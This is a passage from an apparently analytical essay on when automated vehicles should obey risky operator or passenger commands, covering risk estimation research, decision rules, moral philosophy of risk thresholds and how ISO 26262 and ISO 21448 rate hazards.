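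The guarantee covers hidden road users who obey the traffic rules, and Nyberg and colleagues demonstrated it in one scenario with perfect sensing. In an emergency, their planner brakes to a standstill, which works for a parked car behind a crest but wouldn't protect the taxi from an oncoming motorcyclist. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests both in simulation and on a real vehicle. However, that planner assumes that all other vehicles stay in their lanes, and its developers expect its risk estimates to be unreliable around pedestrians.

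The taxi can creep forward to bring its front sensors past a parked van before it commits to the street. If it then has a clear view to 60 metres beyond the far end, it can rule out most cars and motorcyclists. In the invented table, that would leave the pedestrians, at 0.7 in a million. But the front of the taxi sticks out into the street while it is looking.

Waiting helps because hidden road users may move into view. A car driving at 30 km/h behind a 20-metre row of vans has to emerge within 2.4 seconds, so if nothing has appeared after three seconds, no car was driving there at that speed. But a cyclist who has stopped may still be there. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, measured this effect in eight recorded traffic scenes. When their method used 20 frames of sensor history instead of one, the number of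 possible hidden road users fell by 18%, and by 22% for pedestrians alone. These are counts of possibilities, so the probability of meeting someone may have fallen by more or less. The reduction is modest, and the taxi should not treat a short look as proof that the street is empty.

In the earlier example, asking the operator to look again at a fresh picture would reduce the risk from 1.5 to 0.26 in a million. Asking takes a few seconds, which makes almost no difference in the side street but may matter on the motorway if the car is on fire.

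### Estimating risk while driving

Until recently, risk estimates for an ADS were either fast or careful. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as expected severity, which is the severity of every possible collision weighted by its probability. The method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles, which slightly overstate its size and so make the estimate more cautious. Each pair of circles has its own severity formula, so a hit on the driver's door can count for more than one on the rear bumper. On a laptop, one estimate took 0.26 milliseconds with two circles per vehicle and 0.43 with three. Calculating severity as well as collision probability added less than 0.01 milliseconds.

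The severity estimates are less convincing than the speed. In two test cases the vehicles travelled at 15 and 5 m/s, once towards each other and once in the same direction. At first contact, the estimated risk was only about a third higher in the head-on case. The example formula adds the squares of the two speeds for a head-on collision and subtracts them for a rear-end one, which gives 250 against 200 before any weighting. But when two cars stay together after impact, the energy that crushes them depends on the square of their closing speed, which gives 400 against 100. An ADS using the example formula would therefore underestimate the severity of head-on collisions, which wrong-way driving makes likely. Tolksdorf and colleagues suggest more accurate formulas that could replace it. They give no error rate against real crashes.

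Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, tested a system that checks passengers' commands against their predicted consequences. A language model first classifies the command. Before each decision, the system predicts how nearby vehicles would move over the next two seconds if it took each available action, such as braking or changing lane. The model uses these predictions to choose an action. In one case, a passenger asked to move left while a car was approaching in that lane. A version without predictions obeyed at once and collided 0.95 seconds later, whereas the full system waited 1.5 seconds and then changed lane safely.

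Qu and colleagues compared several ways of predicting, each over 500 runs in simulated merging traffic and 500 in replayed recordings of real motorways.

| Prediction available to the model | Collisions in simulated traffic | Collisions in replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Other vehicles keep their speed | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Learned model of how others react | 2.4% | 2.8% |
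| Copy of the simulator, impossible in a real car | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Almost any prediction helps a great deal. Compared with the simple method, the learned model made little difference to collisions but clearly improved how the car handled stop commands. The simple method assumes that the car behind will not brake, so in simulation it treated slowing down as a rear-end danger in 36% of decisions after a stop command, compared with 9% for the learned model. The simple method brought the car to a halt in 90 of 100 cases, and the learned model did so in all 100. In replayed traffic, the learned model detected 93% of dangerous actions and raised a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. This is slightly better evidence than the invented operator with the fresh picture provides.

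These results don't show that a car can judge the motorway stop. The simulated road has no hard shoulder, so Qu and colleagues counted a stop in a live lane as a success if nobody hit the car during the run, which lasted ten seconds at most. That is too short to include a gentle stop from motorway speed, let alone the traffic that arrives afterwards. Predicting two seconds ahead is also not enough for the seven-second drive up the one-way street. The system used exact positions instead of sensor data, and nobody has tested it in a vehicle. Its collision rate of 2.4% per run is also far above the risks discussed here, such as the taxi's stipulated 0.05% chance of a collision.

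### Three decision rules

Even with a perfect risk estimate, the ADS needs a rule for acting on it. One option is to choose the action with the least expected harm. Another is to refuse any command whose risk exceeds a fixed limit, here a 1 in a million chance of a death. A third is to refuse any command unless the vehicle could avoid every reasonably foreseeable road user. In the table's scenario, parked vans hide the far end of the street.

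| Situation | Risk of obeying, in a million | Risk of waiting, in a million | Least expected harm | Fixed limit | Avoid every foreseeable road user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator gives no information about the street | 2.5 | 0.5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Operator says "clear", fresh picture | 0.26 | 0.5 | Obey | Obey | Refuse |
| Operator says "clear", stale picture | 1.5 | 0.5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
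| Lorry past a blind bend, no information | 2.5 | 10 | Obey | Refuse | Refuse |

Minimising expected harm depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If each of the three factors could be three times too high or too low, the 2.5 in a million could be anything from 0.09 to 68 in a million. But the rule only requires the ADS to identify the safer option, and some errors affect both options equally. In the blind-bend case, the chance that a collision kills is 0.5% for both options, so an error in that figure would not change the decision. A more serious difficulty is that a vehicle designed only to minimise harm would rarely have a reason to drive. The designer has to give the journey some value, and whether a passenger's ten minutes can count against a cyclist's life is a moral question.

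The estimate also depends on whose harm the ADS counts. An empty taxi that counted only harm to its occupants would put the risk of the one-way street at zero. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a vehicle that minimised its own risk, the risk to others or a balance of the two. Compared with the version that minimised only its own risk, the balanced one took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The purely altruistic version had the highest total risk because it exposed itself to so much. The balanced vehicle also drove more cautiously when others found it hard to predict, as they would a taxi coming the wrong way. The other road users in these simulations did not react to the vehicle, so the percentages may not hold in real traffic.

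A fixed limit is easy to check and hard for an impatient operator to argue with. But at the blind bend, the taxi accepts a risk of 10 in a million by refusing one of 2.5 in a million. An operator can also get round the limit by splitting the 40 metres into four commands of 10 metres, each with a risk of about 0.6 in a million. A designer can fix both faults by applying the limit to the risk difference and to the manoeuvre as a whole, but then the ADS must also estimate the risk of the alternatives, which makes the rule much less simple.

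The third rule depends least on the estimates. Under it, the taxi refuses in all four cases because a motorcyclist could turn in too close to stop. It might obey if a police officer held back traffic at the far end and it drove slowly enough to stop for pedestrians. One objection is that the rule does not distinguish a street with one motorcyclist a day from one with a hundred an hour, and leaves out the danger of waiting. Its defenders can reply that "foreseeable" already excludes remote possibilities, and that the rule protects the motorcyclist when somebody has underestimated the traffic.

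That reply needs a definition of "foreseeable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes that a designer may leave out situations so unusual that, taken together, they occur less often than a set threshold per hour of driving. This could exclude dangerous commands because they are rare. Suppose a taxi accepts a wrong-way command once in 1,000 hours and meets someone on 5% of those occasions. It would then meet someone once in 20,000 hours, and a designer with a threshold of one in 10,000 hours could dismiss the meeting as unforeseeable. As with the English motorway stops, the useful rate is the one for the manoeuvre itself, which here is about 25 meetings per hour of wrong-way driving.

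None of the three rules is best in every row of the table, and a combination seems more defensible than any one alone. Under it, the taxi would normally refuse unless it could avoid the people it might foreseeably meet. It would make an exception only when waiting is more dangerous by a margin larger than the likely error in the estimates.

### A million accepted commands

A risk of 2.5 in a million looks negligible to an operator who will approve the manoeuvre a few dozen times in his career. If a fleet accepts it a million times, the expected number of deaths is 2.5, and the chance that nobody dies is only about 8%. A fleet of 10,000 taxis, each accepting one such command every ten days, would reach a million in under three years. If the taxis had waited instead, at a risk of 0.5 in a million each time, the expected number of deaths would have been 0.5, so the fleet company's policy causes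 two more deaths on average.

An error in the software also affects every vehicle in the fleet until someone corrects it, whereas a driver who misjudges one-way streets endangers the people in his own town. If the true chance that a meeting ends in a collision is 3% instead of 1%, the million commands lead to 7.5 expected deaths.

Counting deaths is a slow way to discover such an error. After 100,000 accepted commands, the company would expect 0.25 deaths if its estimate were right and 0.75 if the risk were three times as high. Even at the higher risk, there is a 47% chance that nobody has died yet. But the company would expect 50 collisions if its estimate were right and 150 if the risk were three times as high. If it records every minor collision, it can therefore find the error while the expected number of deaths is still below one.

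## Whether a small chance of killing someone is permissible

The obvious rule "never obey a command that would harm a person" forbids an automated vehicle from running down a pedestrian on command, but it does not settle whether the taxi may drive 40 metres the wrong way up the one-way street, because nobody knows beforehand whether that will harm anyone.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways to extend an absolute prohibition to uncertain cases. The prohibition can apply whenever there is any chance that the act is of the forbidden kind, only when this is certain, or only when the probability is above some threshold in between.

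Every option carries some risk, so a rule against taking any chance of killing someone would forbid the taxi to enter the side street or to wait behind the lorry. It would also forbid all other road traffic, a conclusion almost nobody accepts. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people are allowed to drive in the town where you live, although this makes it slightly more likely that they will kill you.

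If only certainty counts, the rule forbids almost nothing. Even a pedestrian directly in front of the vehicle may jump clear.

Some absolutists would forbid only intentional harm. The operator intends the taxi to get past the lorry, not to kill a cyclist. This view explains why an order to run someone down is different, but it permits every such wrong-way drive, however dangerous, unless another principle limits harmful side effects. It also doesn't remove the problem of uncertainty. Huemer objects that a person who may harm only the guilty must still decide how sure of someone's guilt he has to be. Similarly, an ADS cannot be certain that a passenger who says "stop now" doesn't want to cause a pile-up.

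### Adding up expected harm

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If the certainty of killing someone is a reason of weight *W* against an act, a probability *p* of killing someone is a reason of weight *p* × *W*. A large enough benefit can outweigh any such reason, although the weight may be so great that this rarely happens. The simplest version adds up everybody's harms and benefits and permits whichever option has the best total.

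In the earlier example, the wrong-way drive raises the risk of a death by 2 in a million, or one extra death per 500,000 drives. If each drive saves one passenger ten minutes, 500,000 drives save about nine and a half years. A cyclist killed at 40 may lose another 40 years. The drives therefore do more harm than good, even if each minute spent waiting behind a lorry counts as a minute of life lost.

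But if the vehicle is a bus with 60 people on board, the same 500,000 drives save about 570 years of waiting. Driving is then better in total even if a minute of waiting is only a tenth as bad as a minute of life lost, although the cyclist faces the same risk as before.

Hansson thinks this is a basic fault of the method, because a large enough advantage to some people can justify any disadvantage to another. In his example, a factory has a gas leak that only one repairman can fix, and he has a 90% chance of dying if he tries. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman causes 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas causes 10. Hansson argues that a rational person may still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

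The usual argument for minimising expected deaths is that it reduces actual deaths in the long run. If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, about a hundred fewer people will die each year. Hansson accepts this argument for large numbers of similar decisions but not for a rare or unique one. It therefore suits a fleet company setting a policy for all its taxis much better than an operator making a single decision about the street on the screen.

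Whatever its faults, the method judges a decision by what people could know when they made it. An engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced, with a 50% chance of collapse, has decided badly even if the bridge holds, and so has an operator whose reckless command happens to hurt nobody. The right choice may even be one that the person making it knows is not the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson in which a doctor has three drugs for a skin complaint. The first would relieve it. One of the other two would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug. Similarly, if one of two side streets is empty and a motorcyclist is coming down the other, an operator who can't tell them apart should leave the taxi behind the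 lorry.

### Setting a threshold

A threshold limits the absolute prohibition to acts whose probability of killing someone exceeds a set level. No benefit justifies those acts, but a large enough benefit justifies a less risky one. The fixed limit of 1 in a million from the earlier decision rules is a simple version of such a threshold.

It is difficult to decide where to set the limit. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for deadly risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He adds that people's acceptance of these levels does not make them acceptable. The levels also concern one person's chance of dying from some hazard, so they can't be applied directly to a single manoeuvre that might kill any of several people. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why an act with a 27% chance of breaking a promise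 should be entirely innocent when one with a 28% chance is strictly forbidden.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised a more technical objection, which Tarsney retells. Two skiers are on different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You may kill a skier who is doing this on purpose but not one who is unaware of it. For each skier, the chance that he is innocent is just below your threshold, so you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is above the threshold, so you may not shoot both.

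The same thing happens with two one-way streets. If each drive carries a risk of 0.9 in a million and the limit is 1 in a million, the taxi may drive up either street, but driving up both carries a risk of about 1.8 in a million, which is over the limit. Splitting one drive into four commands, as the operator did earlier, exploits this weakness.

One reply is to apply the limit to all the agent's actions together. An operator who has approved the first street must then refuse the second. Huemer illustrates the consequences with a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted risk. Over millions of trials, even this court will almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the theory forbids such a court. A jury's standard of proof would also depend on whom its members had convicted before. In a control centre, an operator near the end of a long shift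 would have to refuse commands that a colleague who had just started could approve.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the threshold by basing the prohibition on what each person is entitled to object to. The cyclists in the two streets can each object only to their own risk. Neither risk exceeds the threshold, so both drives are permissible. This stops the risks to different people from adding up, but the two risks still add up if the same cyclist uses both streets.

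Huemer objects that a limit on each person's risk can favour the worse act. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or fire a missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, killing a million people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk, so the limit allows the missile but forbids the shot. A fleet company could likewise spread its wrong-way drives across a city, keep each resident's risk tiny and still expect to kill several people.

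Tarsney would judge each choice on its own and deny that the combined risk of a series also counts. He admits the unwelcome consequence that if you can hit both skiers only with a single bullet, you may not shoot, although you would be permitted to shoot them one after the other. Similarly, the taxi would be permitted to drive the wrong way down two one-way streets in a row if it could stop between them, but not otherwise.

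Tarsney also tries to derive the threshold instead of choosing it. He argues that we should never pick an option if another is at least as likely to reach each level of moral and practical merit, and more likely to reach some level. In his simplest cases, this forbids an act once the chance that it breaks an absolute duty reaches 50%. He concedes that this is far too lax for grave duties such as not punishing the innocent, and treats it as a minimum to which stricter rules can be added, so it is no practical help in deciding whether a taxi may risk killing a cyclist.

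*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) and *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) also use decision theory to defend absolute priorities. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses the proposal to ignore sufficiently small chances. That would make driving permissible again, but a fleet company that ignored a small risk of death on every drive would also be ignoring the deaths it could expect over a million drives.

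### Fair exchanges of risk

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Anyone who imposes a risk, however small, must therefore justify it to the people who bear it. Hansson considers the exposure justified when it is a fair exchange, as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

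Ordinary driving can pass this test. The cyclist puts up with the risk from other people's cars, and in return she can drive, take a bus and have her shopping delivered. One-way streets work the same way, since everyone gives up one direction and nobody has to expect oncoming traffic. A taxi that drives the wrong way benefits from other drivers following the rule it breaks. Letting every careful driver do the same would be fairer, but drivers would then have to expect oncoming traffic.

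Whether the risk is permissible depends largely on how widely the system is defined. Almost any single manoeuvre could be permissible if the system includes all road traffic, because the cyclist gains so much from it, but almost none could be if it includes only this drive, from which she gains nothing. The most reasonable choice is probably the practice the fleet company wants to introduce, letting its taxis drive the wrong way up one-way streets under certain conditions. The company would then have to show what cyclists gain from it.

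### What each person could accept beforehand

Contractualism, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it, permits an act only if it falls under principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Requiring actual consent would be too demanding because, as Hansson observes, if everyone could veto the risks that others impose, people would block one another's driving and heating, and society would stop functioning. Requiring only hypothetical consent avoids these vetoes, but people differ in how cautious they are, and Hansson sees no reason to expect them all to accept the same risks.

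Contractualists also disagree about whether to compare people's objections before or after the outcome is known. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as a dilemma. If they compare actual outcomes, a cyclist who has died has a stronger objection than anyone who would lose ten minutes, but the same reasoning rules out most public policies that create risk. If they compare prospects beforehand, it is unclear how their theory differs from adding up costs and benefits.

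It does differ in the case of the bus. Each passenger can claim only his own ten minutes, so 60 passengers have no stronger claim than one. If one cyclist bears the whole added risk of 2 in a million and has 40 years to live, she loses 42 minutes of life expectancy, so her claim is stronger than any passenger's. But if 100 people are equally likely to be the victim, each loses only 25 seconds, and a passenger's claim is stronger than any of theirs, although the chance that somebody dies is the same.

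An operator could thus turn a forbidden drive into a permissible one by not finding out who uses the street. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen describes this as a general problem with judging beforehand, because irrelevant information about people's identity becomes morally significant. His alternative counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that many people think a risky practice is justified only if its victims are compensated, but a theory based only on prospects has trouble explaining why victims should be compensated.

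### Three versions of the one-way street

The added risk of a death is 2 in a million in each of three cases. In the first, the taxi's only passenger is an adult who knows the risk and wants to go. Barriers keep everyone else out of the street, but the taxi might slide into an open trench. In the second, an empty taxi is returning to its depot, and the person at risk is a cyclist who gains nothing from the journey. In the third, the cyclist is at risk and the journey would save a passenger ten minutes.

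| Approach | Passenger alone at risk, and consents | Empty taxi, cyclist at risk | Passenger saves ten minutes, cyclist at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Refuse, unless his choice shows that the time is worth the risk to him | Refuse, unless the saving is very large | Refuse for one passenger, permit for a full bus |
| Threshold of 1 in a million | Permit, if the prohibition protects only people who have not consented | Refuse | Refuse, whatever the passenger gains |
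| Fair exchange | Permit | Refuse | Refuse, unless the practice also benefits her |
| Acceptability beforehand | Permit | Refuse, unless somebody is waiting for the taxi | Refuse if she bears the whole risk, permit if 100 people share it |

The approaches differ most in how much weight they give the passenger's convenience. Under the threshold approach, convenience is irrelevant once the risk exceeds the limit, while under the expected-harm approach, every minute the passenger saves counts. The case for refusing looks strongest when the cyclist gains nothing, because the drive is then permissible under either approach only if some unusual fact holds.

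Consent resolves fewer cases than the first column suggests. A passenger does not consent to this particular risk by accepting the fleet company's terms of service, and a child cannot consent at all. Risks on public streets also rarely fall on only one person. A passenger who says "stop now" on the motorway accepts the risk to himself but cannot consent on behalf of the driver behind.

### From choosing victims to distributing risk

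Early public debate about the ethics of automated vehicles concentrated on forced choices between victims. It drew on the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) pointed out that a vehicle makes ethical decisions even when no crash is imminent. Driving at any useful speed involves some risk, so the vehicle or its programmer must decide how much to accept and how to divide it among the people affected. His *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) warned that the field could be marginalised if the public came to see the trolley problem as the only ethical question, and proposed risk management as an alternative.

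The one-way street example supports Goodall's view, because the decision is about who should face a small chance of becoming a victim. Nobody has to choose a victim, and most wrong-way drives there would end without one.

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended handling dilemmas through principles of risk distribution and reducing inequalities between well-protected and vulnerable road users. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), by Geisslinger and colleagues, put similar ideas into a cost function that combines low total risk, priority for the worst-off and equal treatment. Their 2022 paper, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, added responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk, and tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

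These principles can conflict even over the taxi's speed. Suppose that at 20 km/h the drive carries a risk of 1.6 in a million for people on two wheels and 0.7 for pedestrians. At 10 km/h, the figures are 1.9 and 0.2, because the taxi can stop for pedestrians but spends longer in the street. The total risk is lower at 10 km/h, at 2.1 in a million against 2.3. Priority for the worst-off favours 20 km/h, because people on two wheels bear the greatest risk at both speeds and their risk is lower at 20 km/h. A planner can combine the two principles only if somebody decides how much each should count.

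In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman rejects the search for the right weights. He imagines robotaxis that reduce their affluent riders' risk to zero and triple the risk to poorer pedestrians. Total deaths fall, so by that single number the riders' gain outweighs the pedestrians' loss. He would instead require a vehicle to meet several separate constraints. It must be no more dangerous overall than human drivers, must not shift substantial risk onto an identifiable group, and must obey the rules of the road except where circumstances justify a deviation.

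Under this approach, a fleet company could not offset dangerous wrong-way drives with good results elsewhere, which is a clear advantage over using a single total. But defining "substantial" and "justify" again raises the problem of where to set the threshold. Koopman is also writing largely about what the public will accept, and people may accept a risk that is unfair to a minority or reject one that is fair.

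### Whether a human order changes anything

Geisslinger's planner chooses its own path, whereas in the one-way street a human chooses the risk and the ADS carries out the order. Under the expected-harm approach, who chose the risk makes no moral difference, except that the order may be evidence that the street is clear. Hansson thinks a moral judgement of risk must also consider who imposes it, with what intention and with whose consent.

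A human order identifies someone who can be asked for reasons and held to account, and that person may also consent to the risk. But neither the operator nor the passenger can consent on the cyclist's behalf. A human taxi driver who goes the wrong way on his passenger's orders still endangers the cyclist, and few people would excuse him for that reason.

An ADS probably cannot be blamed in this way, but the designers who decided beforehand which commands it would obey can be. They cannot avoid responsibility by making it always refuse, since refusing can endanger people too. Someone who thinks imposing a risk is worse than failing to prevent one will have some preference for refusal, but stopping a taxi in other drivers' way also imposes a risk.

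Dividing the decision between a human and a machine can also produce a risk that nobody has chosen. The operator may approve the drive because he believes the taxi would refuse a dangerous one, while its designers have programmed it to treat his approval as proof that he has checked the street. If he has looked only briefly, the cyclist is in danger because each safeguard depends on the other.

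## How safety standards define unreasonable risk

Vehicle safety standards allow automated vehicles to pose some risk. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the definitions behind that phrase. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and unreasonable risk is risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition sets no numerical limit, so an engineer deciding whether 2 in a million is too much for the cyclist in the one-way street still faces the moral disagreement about thresholds and fair exchange.

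While designing a vehicle, manufacturers list the dangerous things it could do and give each one a letter rating, which they use to decide how rigorously to develop the parts that prevent it. The rating therefore determines how much care goes into the software that checks wrong-way commands. But manufacturers assign it to a whole class of situations, long before any operator looks at a particular street, so it can't be used to decide whether a taxi should accept the command it has just received. The ADS has to estimate the risk of that command while driving. A high rating means that a mistake about the manoeuvre would be serious, but it doesn't forbid the manoeuvre.

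### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3. Lindland (2023), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, equates S1 with minor to moderate injuries, S2 with serious to severe injuries and S3 with critical to fatal injuries. Exposure (E0 to E4) is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability (C0 to C3) rates whether the people involved can still avoid the harm, and at C3 they mostly cannot.

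The scores together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard uses a table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the table to a sum. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is 6 or below, or any score is zero, the hazard gets no level and ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

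Adding scores works like multiplying probabilities if each step on a scale represents about the same factor. But nobody can convert a C back into a numerical probability because, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out, the standard estimates the probability of harm only implicitly.

Engineers also have to rate the risk as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020). A designer therefore can't lower the rating of wrong-way driving by pointing out that the taxi checks the street first. The rating determines how dependable that check has to be.

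In the next table, a software fault has made the ADS accept a command that it should have refused. The scores are invented.

| What the ADS wrongly does | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives up the one-way street at 10 km/h towards a car, with a clear view | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |
| Drives up it at 20 km/h between parked vans as a motorcyclist turns in | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | B |
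| The same at night, with little traffic | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | A |
| The same in the daytime, at 50 km/h | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Brakes hard from 110 km/h with a lorry close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Brakes hard from 110 km/h with a car close behind | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Brakes gently and stands in a live lane, visible from far off | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| Brakes hard in a queue crawling at 15 km/h | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | QM |

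The lorry scores higher than the car because of its weight. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a common method of estimating severity from the change in speed that a collision causes. In the earlier braking example, the cars collided with a speed difference of 55 km/h. If they weigh the same and stay together, the speed of each changes by about 28 km/h. A 40-tonne lorry hitting a two-tonne car with the same speed difference would change the car's speed by about 52 km/h.

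Exposure is the easiest score to manipulate. "The taxi is in a narrow one-way street" might get E4, while "the taxi is in a narrow one-way street at night, with vans on both sides, as a motorcyclist turns in" gets E2 at most. A team can therefore lower every rating without making anyone safer by dividing one situation into many narrow ones. An operator can get round a risk limit in a similar way by splitting the 40 metres into four commands.

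When one protective function covers several hazardous situations, it usually has to meet the highest level assigned to any of them. If the vehicle uses motorways, its check on stop commands may therefore have to meet level D, although the same stop would be nearly harmless at four in the morning. Designing the check for the worst case is sensible because it has to work then too, but assuming the worst case would be a poor way to decide about a stop on an empty road.

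### A published rating

Manufacturers normally keep their ratings confidential, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives ratings for a driverless truck that shields roadworks on the hard shoulders of German motorways. The truck travels at no more than 12 km/h, and one of its most serious hazards is drifting into the live traffic lane.

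At first, preventing this was a level D requirement for the sensors, the control software and the steering. The team then limited the steering angle so that a faulty truck would enter the lane more slowly and other drivers would have more time to react. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017), which covers the same truck, rates controllability as C3 for a fast entry and C1 for a slow one. Level D requires the maximum score on all three scales, which add up to 10, so a drop of two points gives 8, which is level B.

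The steering limit itself now had to meet level D, but a limit on an angle is much simpler to build and test than software that interprets the road. The same method could work for commands. A separate limiter could cap speed at 10 km/h while the taxi drives against the direction of the street, or cap braking at 2 m/s² when a passenger asks to stop without giving a reason. The limiter would then need the high rating, and the software that interprets the command could have a lower one. A braking limiter would be less simple, though, because it would need an exception for obstacles ahead.

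Stolte and colleagues rated failure to detect an obstacle on the hard shoulder as QM, because people can generally cope with a truck moving at 12 km/h. They took some exposure values from data but relied entirely on expert judgement for severity and controllability, so another team might well have assigned different ratings.

### Controllability when nobody is at the wheel

In rating controllability, ISO 26262 counts the reactions of the driver, passengers and others near the vehicle. The driver usually matters most in an ordinary car, but the taxi has no driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262* bases controllability on what an average driver could do, and so expects the score to rise to C3 for most automated vehicles at level 3 or above. Stolte and colleagues instead base it on the surrounding traffic when the vehicle is empty. For the car standing visibly in a live lane, this choice lowers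 the result from D to B.

Counting other people's reactions fits the standard's definition and is realistic, since the driver behind often prevents the collision. But it gives the manufacturer credit for the skill of someone who never agreed to be part of the safety system. *STEAM & MoSAFE* also warns that other road users can often do little to control the event. If a car brakes hard to a stop with another car one second behind, a following driver who reacts in one second still hits it.

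Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose splitting controllability in two. Transferability (T) describes how reliably the vehicle can switch to a fallback and reach a safe state in time. Predictability (P) describes how well others can anticipate what it will do. Both run from 0, the best, to 3, and the combined score is

C = min(3, T + penalty)

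where the penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A car that reaches the hard shoulder gets T1, and one that can only stop in its lane gets T2. If other drivers can anticipate the manoeuvre, the scores are C1 and C2. If they often cannot (P2), stopping in the lane becomes C3.

Shinde and colleagues also compare the fallback a manufacturer claims with the one the vehicle can achieve in the actual situation. If a car designed to reach the hard shoulder is on an English motorway without one and can't reach an emergency area, its fallback is one class worse than claimed. The manufacturer would then have to qualify the claim, test further or keep the car off such roads.

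Their measure of predictability counts abrupt braking against the vehicle unless there is an "observable or validated explanation", such as a hidden pedestrian or a sudden obstacle. It is unclear whether a passenger's "stop now" would qualify. The driver behind can't hear the passenger, but he may not see the hidden pedestrian either, and braking for the pedestrian doesn't count against the vehicle. The measure therefore combines whether the braking was justified with whether anyone could have expected it, although only the warning he gets makes a difference to the driver behind.

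The measure also requires the vehicle's intended manoeuvre to become clear before the other person has to commit to a response, and this part fits the one-way street better. A motorcyclist who turns into the street and finds a taxi facing him may not know whether it will stop, reverse or keep coming. Shinde and colleagues offer their scores as supplementary evidence and have not calibrated them against crashes, so a manufacturer could not yet rely on them to justify a lower rating.

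### Dangerous commands without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so it doesn't cover a collision in which the taxi and its operator both do exactly what the designers intended and the taxi still hits a cyclist behind a van. Koopman and Widen point out the standard's implicit assumption that a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

ISO 21448 (2022) fills this gap by covering hazards that arise from incomplete requirements or the limits of the technology. On the one-way street, the designers may have forgotten that cyclists can legally ride against the flow, or the van may block the sensors' view. On the motorway, speech recognition might turn "don't stop now" into "stop now". In the standard, a triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. Engineers have to search for these conditions before and after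 the vehicle enters service.

ISO 21448 mostly refers to ISO 26262 for evaluating the risk. It also requires acceptance criteria, which are tests for whether the remaining risk is reasonable. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives the example of a maximum crash rate for each severity class, perhaps expressed as the average distance between crashes. A manufacturer may set separate criteria for particular combinations of behaviour and circumstances, so it could have one just for wrong-way driving on command. That would be more informative than a rate per kilometre, which a rare manoeuvre barely affects.

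ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but many dangerous commands are not misuse. The AVSC recommends that every fleet-managed level 4 or 5 vehicle have a passenger emergency stop, an emergency call function or both. A passenger who presses a stop button because he smells smoke is using it as intended, even if stopping there is dangerous. A remote assistant who approves a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed is also using the system as intended.

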